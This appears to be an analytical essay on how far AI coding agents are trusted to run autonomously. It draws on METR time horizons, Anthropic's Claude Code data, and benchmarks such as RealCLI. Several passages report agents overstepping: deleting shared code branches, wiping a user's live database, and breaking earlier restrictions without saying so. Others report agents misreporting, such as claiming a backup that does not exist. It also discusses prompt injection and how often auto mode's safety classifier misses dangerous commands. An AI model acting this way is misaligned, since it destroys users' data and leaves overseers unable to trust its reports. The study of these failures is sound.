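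If the office manager's hour-long spreadsheet job were as clear and checkable as METR's tasks, the model with the 27-hour horizon would succeed about 94% of the time on the illustrative curve. With the invented timings used earlier, full delegation would take about 20 minutes on average, compared with 38 for step-by-step assistance. A long horizon can therefore save users time, provided they would accept a result that passes METR's checks.

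### Code that passes tests but not review

That condition often fails in software. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, counts an agent's code as correct if it passes the project's tests. When METR examined whether maintainers of such projects would accept passing code, they rejected about half of it for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, a summary from April 2026. METR had also seen missing documentation and style problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents may do better on both counts.

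If the manager also rejected half of the spreadsheets that passed, the 94% would fall to 47%, and delegation would take about 55 minutes on average. Step-by-step assistance would again be faster. But this assumes that every rejected result needs the full 75-minute repair, and code that works but breaks a naming rule usually needs much less. If the passing results that the manager rejected took only ten minutes each to fix, the average would be about 24 minutes. So whether delegation saves time depends on both the rejection rate and how long the owner needs to make a passing result acceptable.

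A rejection isn't necessarily final. A user could ask the agent to try again, and maintainers often send back human contributors' work too.

### Tasks that take people equally long

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of multi-hour research jobs at the company without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A user who knew only the overall 46% would delegate too little monitoring and too much coding.

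*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming tasks that take experts more than 1,000 minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% of them. METR put the same model's horizon at about 12 hours, which on the illustrative slope would predict a success rate of about 43%. Much of the difference is probably because the researchers started with about a thousand tasks and dropped those that OpenAI's Codex already handled well.

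Supplying a human plan and guiding the agent during the work each raised scores on these tasks more than letting the agent correct itself after seeing the test results. An agent's score when working alone can therefore understate what it and a user would achieve together.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that progress on three other measures has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A person who writes grant proposals shouldn't expect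 a 27-hour horizon to apply to that work.

Some critics think the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work is enormous. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style estimates of time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, which may account for part of the gap. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible to complete as described. Still, these errors would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold difference.

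### How precise the horizon is and what it is for

Estimates for the newest models are also imprecise. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set contained few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much such guesses matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could really be between about 12 and 62 hours. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the horizon lengths, which are what a user needs when deciding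 what to delegate now.

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes the aim of its capabilities work as better predicting capabilities that could lead to people losing control of AI, which is a different question from that user's. Testing what an agent can do without help makes sense for that purpose, and a 50% success rate is alarming enough if the task is dangerous. The same programme aims to understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities, which METR evidently does not regard as settled. METR studies users' time separately, in its productivity trials.

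### How long Claude Code runs

Anthropic can observe real users instead of test tasks. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. One of the paper's main measures is the length of a *turn*, which lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, whether it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted by the user.

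Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Someone who gives the agent 20 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once every 50 days. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed.

The longest turns shortened somewhat again after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that many new users had arrived and that people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Either change would shorten the turns even if no individual user had become more cautious.

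Turn length also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If an agent spent an entire 45-minute turn producing output, Fast Mode would cut the turn to 18 minutes, although the agent would do the same work with no more supervision. Running several subagents at once also shortens turns. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

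A long turn can also be unsuccessful, because the measure counts time whether or not the agent is making progress. Devin's impossible hosting job lasted more than a day and would have scored very high on this measure. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 32% because the user had to add technical context or correct something. An agent can also run for a long time because it failed to ask a question it should have asked in the first minute.

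From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the study's most direct support for the idea that more autonomy and better results can go together. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the models and the product both improved during those months. People may have stepped in less because the agent had become better, in which case stepping in less did not cause the better results.

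The later study of about 400,000 sessions has the same difficulty. An instruction from an apparent expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts also succeeded more often. Expertise could easily explain both, since someone who knows the subject can write an instruction that lets the agent do more useful work. Anthropic also found that when a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

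### Approving less and interrupting more

In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code around ten times.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that auto-approval overstates how much control people have given up. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

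There is probably a selection effect too. People rarely reach 750 sessions with a tool that keeps failing them, so the experienced group consists mostly of people whose work suited Claude Code or who were good at directing it. They might have auto-approved more even early on. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show how much each changed.

The auto-approval rate has since become harder to interpret as a sign of trust. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, so anyone who auto-approved had chosen to. Now that auto mode is the default on several plans, a rising rate may only mean that people have left the setting alone.

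### Do users hold agents back?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares METR's estimated time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile turn length, which was about 42 minutes.

Anthropic cites two figures together as a sign that practice lags behind capability, though it says they are not directly comparable. The five hours are the time a person would need for the task, and the 42 minutes are the time the agent ran. An agent that completes a five-hour task in 42 minutes would produce both numbers even if no one restricted it, so the figures can't support that conclusion.

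Its better argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. If the models' abilities had been the only limit, each release should have lengthened the turns at once. So habits, trust and product design probably affect how long people let an agent run. That doesn't show that users would benefit from letting it run longer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have also argued that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell agents, which is a reason to want stronger evidence.

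Another explanation is that people stop an agent when its work would start to take too much effort to check. Suppose a user has a job that takes five hours by hand and an agent with the illustrative 27-hour curve. The agent completes the whole job correctly about 80% of the time. A user who hands over the whole job at once and redoes any failed work by hand therefore spends an average of about one hour redoing it.

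The user could also divide the job into five one-hour parts and check each before continuing. The agent would fail at about 6% of the parts, and redoing them would take an average of about 19 minutes in total. This saves 41 minutes of redoing but adds four checks. If a check takes less than about ten minutes, stopping the agent every hour saves time overall, even though it could attempt the whole job alone. If a check takes half an hour, leaving the agent alone is better.

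The example assumes that each check finds every error and that the job divides neatly, but it shows how sensible behaviour can create a gap between capability and use. Some support for this explanation comes from Anthropic's footnotes, where the company notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, whereas in law, medicine or finance checking may take much more effort and trust may develop more slowly.

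When checking an agent's work takes a lot of effort, people can also respond by checking less instead of delegating less. Among Anthropic's business customers and other developers who build their own agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude produced these figures by reading the records, and it tended to see human involvement where there was none.

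To choose between the two explanations, Anthropic would need to know how people did after giving agents more freedom, including how long they spent checking the work and whether it proved sound. Its records don't include this. Anthropic says it collects them for safety reasons, to learn how much risk agents take on in practice and whether people can still intervene. It recommends against rules that would require approval of every action.

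### Freelance projects and an employer's standard

Other evaluators judge the finished work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

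This measure is closer to task success than an automatic test is, and it rose sixteenfold, from 2.5% to 41.3%. Even so, that may be only just enough for someone who delegates everything to break even. With the invented spreadsheet timings, delegation takes an average of 88 minutes at the lower success rate and 59 minutes at the higher one, compared with 60 minutes by hand.

A client who can't do the work at all can still hire a freelancer if the agent fails, and loses only the agent's fee and the time it took to notice the poor result. The index doesn't measure whether such clients can tell the 41% from the rest. But it counts a result slightly worse than the professional's as a failure, even if the client would happily use it.

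Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a different standard. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The models scored 41.3% on one measure and zero on the other because the standards were different. Freelance clients usually ask for a self-contained product, whereas Epoch AI's research tasks required people to decide what was worth finding out. On those research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Epoch AI also knows its own requirements better than any outside grader could, so it is a good example of a demanding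 user, though its work is not typical.

The models fell short on every task, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so much of their work was acceptable. How useful an 82% draft is depends on how easily someone can find and fix the remaining 18%. The models would be unreliable help because they preferred their own output to better work by people.

The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, although they differed by 17 points on Epoch AI's own work. Someone choosing an agent by benchmark scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

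### What RealCLI checks besides the result

All of these measures leave out how an agent treats its user while it works. In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that separately from success. Their benchmark has 101 command-line tasks, such as cleaning data, writing reports and repairing software, each in two versions. In the autonomous version, the agent receives complete instructions at the start. In the interactive version, a simulated user following a script makes an incomplete request, then supplies the rest over time, corrects the agent, changes requirements and decides whether to authorise risky actions.

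The script also creates six situations per task that test how the agent behaves. They fall into five groups.

| What the check concerns | Example of a situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Its plan fails because of an error | Change the plan and tell the user |
| Steerability | The user stated a restriction many messages ago | Keep to the restriction |
| Observation and recovery | A command falsely reports that it saved a file | Read the file back to make sure |
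| Trust calibration | Some tests fail, and the user asks whether everything passed | Disclose the failures |
| Safety and risk | The user approved one dangerous operation earlier | Ask again before the next one |

Many of these checks match problems real users have had. Jason Lemkin, for example, told Replit's agent to change nothing, which is the kind of restriction in the second row. An AI judge decides whether the agent passed, giving more weight to what happened to the files than to what the agent wrote. An agent that reports making a backup fails if no backup exists.

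Among interactive runs that completed the task, 91.0% failed at least one of these checks. The rate is high partly because each task has about 16 checklist items and a run is counted if it misses even one. An agent that passed each item 86% of the time, independently of the others, would also fail at least one in 91% of its runs. Some misses are trivial, such as leaving an unrequested file behind, while others could cause the user to lose data.

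Agents passed 98.8% of the situations in which the user changed requirements several times in a row, but only 54.4% of those that required them to remember an earlier restriction. When instructions conflicted, they responded properly in 29.3% of situations. These results suggest that agents follow the latest message very well but often lose track of the earlier instructions it was supposed to fit with.

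When agents forgot a restriction, the finished work nearly always violated it. The benchmark also assessed communication in some of these cases, and in about half of those the agent passed every communication check. A user would have found the violation only by inspecting the result, because the conversation gave no warning.

Models with high task scores did not always behave well. In one set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 47.5% of the interactive tasks but scored zero on safety and risk. A model gets credit for a type of situation only if it passes at least 75% of the time, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not reliably safe in any type of situation, though it may still have handled some risks safely.

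On average, interacting with the scripted user made almost no difference to success. Across 11 models running in Claude Code, agents completed 47.4% of the tasks alone and 46.8% with the user. When the user took part, 17.9% of the runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that user participation does not reliably improve success.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to real users. The scripted user could only provide information the autonomous agent had received at the start, so the comparison tests whether agents can cope with getting the same information in pieces. Real users, like the office manager, often know things they left out of the request. To measure what such a user contributes, the benchmark would have to give the autonomous agent only the incomplete opening request and count the minutes the user spends on the conversation.

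## Why companies ship more autonomous modes

Companies keep letting agents do more before a person must step in, even though published autonomy scores leave out the user's time. The reasons they give mostly concern interruptions and safety. Their prices and financial filings also show commercial incentives, but that doesn't prove those incentives motivated the decision.

### Claude Code's auto mode

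Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced an alternative in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions in the user's place. Routine actions go ahead, but the classifier blocks actions that look destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's project. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August and announced the same change for most of its Claude apps in October.

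Anthropic gives two reasons for making Claude Code more autonomous. Constant prompts keep users from starting a large task and walking away, and they lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve nearly all requests to run a command or change a file but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People therefore seem quite willing to use their judgement when asked about the work itself, which is a good argument for keeping plan approval even if the other prompts are removed.

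Anthropic tested the fatigue argument on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that a person caught, so using both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers had less to lose in a test environment and may have been more careless than usual, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

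Real sessions also suggest, though less clearly, that auto mode is safer than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries most about *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions to the agent in material it reads, such as a web page or a software package. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent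 confirmation, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. It is also hard to tell from the test how much protection auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without permission checks.

How much a user gains from auto mode depends on how they handled permission prompts before. About a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and auto mode adds a safeguard for people who worked that way. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping in an early test.

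Anthropic has fairly good evidence on whether auto mode is safer than prompts that people don't read, but much less on whether users end up with better work or spend less time on it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That figure measures how often Claude stops, but not whether it stops when it should.

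### Who pays for a long run

Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an article on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. These customers pay for the *tokens*, or fragments of text, that the model reads and writes, so an agent that works for an hour usually earns Anthropic far more than a quick answer in a chat window.

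The filing shows that Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, according to the Chinese-language report 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). This compares the heaviest Claude Code users with average users of other products, so it exaggerates how much more a typical person would spend after switching to an agent. Still, Anthropic has a financial incentive to promote agents. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth and says customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps.

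A company that only wanted to sell more tokens probably wouldn't make each task cheaper, though. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. Anthropic may well expect them to, but it also has competitors who could undercut it.

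A flat subscription reverses the incentive, because the seller pays for the computing and earns nothing extra from a longer run. In July 2025, GitHub announced that each session of its autonomous coding agent would use one "premium request" from the user's allowance, no matter how complex the task (GitHub, 2025). By April 2026, it had paused new sign-ups for individual plans and tightened usage limits because of long, parallel agent sessions (Willison, 2026). It then moved to billing by use, explaining that a quick question and a multi-hour autonomous session could cost the user the same and that it had been absorbing much of the extra cost (GitHub, 2026).

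Anthropic had the same problem. When it announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said one subscriber on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also told subscribers by email that people running Claude around the clock in the background were straining capacity for everyone (quoted in VentureBeat, *anthropic throttles claude rate limits devs call foul*). In April 2026, it stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans for OpenClaw, a popular tool for agents that run continuously, and made them pay by use instead (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026).

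Anthropic first made auto mode the default for subscribers, whose longer runs cost it money, and left it optional for Enterprise and API customers (those who connect their own software to Claude). If selling tokens had been the main reason for the change, Anthropic would probably have started with the customers who pay by use. This is only limited evidence against that motive, because Anthropic said it was giving business customers' administrators time to review the change and planned to extend the default to them within about a month. Longer runs could also raise subscription revenue, since users who reach their usage limits sooner may buy a larger plan.

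### Labour savings, scores and usage targets

Companies that sell agents are interested in what employers spend on staff. In its filing, Anthropic says that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion a year in economic value, though Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that this is not the same as revenue available to AI companies. Anthropic describes its agents as "Virtual Collaborators" that work alongside people rather than replace them. But an agent that needs constant supervision saves an employer little labour, so a seller who hopes to capture some of that value has good reason to reduce the supervision.

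Many buyers have been disappointed so far. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The survey covers AI in general, so it can't show whether these companies wanted more autonomous agents or just better ones.

Companies also compete on published measures of autonomy. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 compared the model's Remote Labor Index score with that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such scores clearly matter for marketing, but they don't explain auto mode well. Agents in these tests normally work with no user present to approve anything, so changing a product's default doesn't improve its score. This competition more plausibly affects what companies train their models to do.

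Some of the demand comes from employers who measure AI use itself. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, most developers said their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity. Agents also make the software company's pull request target much easier to reach. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating the repeatable parts of their jobs, Vorwerck reports. It also made auto mode the default for everyone. Encouraging employees to experiment may be a sensible way to find out where agents help, and it differs from rewarding them for tokens used. In either case, though, a seller can win the whole company's business by persuading a manager who will never check most of the agents' work.

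### Rewarding what is easy to count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure, and so reward, only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't cover them.

Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. An extra unit of effort is worth *B*<sub>1</sub> to the employer on the measured task and *B*<sub>2</sub> on the other. For every extra unit the worker puts into the measured task, they withdraw *k* units from the unmeasured one. If the worker doesn't mind risk, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of measured effort reduces to

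*reward* = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *k* *B*<sub>2</sub>

Let *B*<sub>1</sub> be 10 and *B*<sub>2</sub> be 8. If effort on one task took nothing away from the other, the employer should pay the full 10. If *k* is 0.75, the best reward falls to 4, because each unit gained on the measured task loses the employer 6 on the other. If *k* is 1.25, the employer should pay nothing for measured output and offer a fixed wage. In the full model, noisy measurement is another reason to give a smaller reward to a worker who dislikes risk, but even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only half the job.

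Applying this to Claude Code is an interpretation that neither Holmström and Milgrom nor Anthropic has proposed. The "worker" is the team that develops the product, and customers and investors supply the reward. They can easily see pull requests, revenue and the time between interruptions, but not whether a user understood the code, how long a colleague spent checking it, or how much repair it needed six months later. If improving the visible results takes engineers away from the less visible ones, the product will tend to improve in the ways customers can easily see. The figures Anthropic published with auto mode fit this account, since they cover blocked commands, pull requests and uninterrupted work, but not the user's total time.

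The fit is far from perfect. Anthropic also published the classifier's miss rate and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves, neither of which improves the headline numbers. It may also measure repairs and checking time privately. And *k* can be negative, meaning work on the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. A more capable model will often produce both more pull requests and better code, and in that case rewarding pull requests does some good. The theory predicts problems only where the two tasks compete, for example when engineers must choose between making the agent run longer and making its work easier to check.

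### So-so automation

A different worry is that employers will adopt agents barely better than the people they replace. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides the effect of automation on workers into parts. The *displacement effect* is the loss of tasks that people used to do. The *productivity effect* works in the other direction, because cheaper production raises demand, including demand for workers in the tasks that machines can't do. People may also gain entirely new tasks.

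An employer has a reason to automate as soon as a machine is even slightly cheaper than a worker. Automation displaces workers, but if the machine is far cheaper, it also creates a large productivity effect that may make up for the displacement. A machine that is only slightly cheaper displaces the same workers and creates almost no productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "so-so" technology and argue that workers have more to fear from it than from a brilliant one.

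Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could be either. This too is an interpretation, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a clerk who earns $30 an hour takes an hour to clean a customer list. With the agent, a manager who earns $56 an hour spends 15 minutes instructing it and checking the list, plus 75 minutes on repairs if the result is bad. The agent's fee is $1.

| | Clerk | Agent, right 80% of the time | Agent, right 95% of the time |
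|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time | 60 min | none | none |
| Manager's average time | none | 30 min | 18.75 min |
| Total cost | $30 | $29 | $18.50 |

The clerk loses an hour's work in either case, but the employer saves $1 at 80% and $11.50 at 95%. The larger saving is enough to pay for other things, perhaps including other work for the clerk. The example assumes the manager spent no time instructing or checking the clerk, which makes the agent look worse than it probably is.

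The fee hardly matters in either case. Office users' bills average less than $75 a month, which this manager earns in about an hour and 20 minutes. The first agent is so-so because it takes up the manager's time, and an employer who overlooks that time will think the agent saves $29. That employer could adopt the agent even if it were right only half the time, when the true cost would be $50.

Better models should move many products out of the so-so range, because a higher success rate leaves fewer mistakes to fix. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account also concerns wages and jobs across an economy, not individual users' satisfaction. A manager may be delighted with an agent that saves the firm very little money if it spares them from supervising someone.

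### The case for letting users choose

These theories explain how companies could sell too much autonomy, but they aren't evidence that companies do. Customers choose these modes, pay for them and come back, which is a strong reason to think that companies mostly don't.

Users know far more about their own work than a researcher who gives them a 40-minute task. They know which jobs are tedious, which mistakes would matter and what else they could do with the time. They had also moved towards more autonomy before Anthropic changed the default, by approving whole categories of commands in advance or switching the checks off, so it is hard to argue that the company imposed it on them. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had started building a substitute for auto mode before it came out.

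Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice, Kahn reports, while Anthropic has committed itself to at least $475 billion in future computing purchases. If its agents kept wasting customers' time, it could lose revenue it needs to pay for that computing. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost. But Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers it measures were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

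Companies also learn things from early use that they can't learn from laboratory tests. Anthropic built one of its tests for auto mode from real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent wiped Jason Lemkin's live database. If companies held back every autonomous mode until it was flawless, they would learn much more slowly which failures to prevent. But early users suffer the failures, and later users get most of the benefit. Anthropic drew its test cases from its own employees' sessions, so a company can gain at least some of this experience before it changes the default for everyone else.

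Finally, a slow agent can still save its user time. The Nuro engineer once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. Suppose the engineer could have written all three in four hours, and needs half an hour to check and finish each one. The agent was slower than the engineer would have been, but it saved two and a half hours because nobody was waiting for it. The engineer also runs three or four sessions in parallel during the day, which would be impossible if each one kept stopping for approval.

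### Costs that the person choosing doesn't see

This argument is convincing when the person who chooses the mode also bears the consequences and notices them soon. A programmer who uses an agent for a private script, pays for the tokens and sees within minutes whether the script works is in a good position to judge the mode. If they keep using it for the next hundred scripts, an outsider would need strong evidence to say they are wrong.

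It becomes weaker as more of the cost falls elsewhere. Let *b* be the time an agent saves the user, *c* the time they know they will spend on instructing and checking it, and *h* any cost that is hidden, delayed or borne by someone else. The user chooses the agent if *b* > *c*, but it saves time overall only if

*b* > *c* + *h*

Suppose the agent saves 40 minutes of writing and the user spends 15 on instructions and checks. The user gains 25 minutes and will sensibly use the agent again. If a colleague then needs 20 extra minutes to review the result, the team still gains five. If weaker understanding of the code also adds an average of ten minutes to later repairs, the team loses five minutes overall, but the user wouldn't see that loss in their own day's work.

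All three kinds of drawback appeared in the studies. The developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down, the students who built a game with an agent missed out on understanding that a professional might need later, and reviewers at several companies did much of the extra work.

Pricing can also hide what an autonomous run uses. When GitHub charged one request per session, users had no reason to ask whether a three-hour run was worth the computing. Billing by use gives them a reason, and some customers have cut back in response, but the bill still leaves out the colleague's 20 minutes. Similarly, the ninefold growth in spending shows that customers expected to benefit, not how much they gained after checking and repairs. Some of that growth probably also came from small trials that expanded to company-wide use.

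Some people use an autonomous mode they didn't choose. An employer, such as Garner Health, may have chosen it for them, or it may be the product's default.

A user's choices are more informative when they vary with the work. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all their own coding, but turns it off when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, likes auto mode for short investigations but checks every action by hand on live systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent message other people without asking. Anthropic picked these customers because they were pleased with the product, so their examples don't show how common such habits are. But their choices depend on who a mistake would harm and how hard it would be to undo, which suggests that they are weighing the risks rather than just accepting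 the default.
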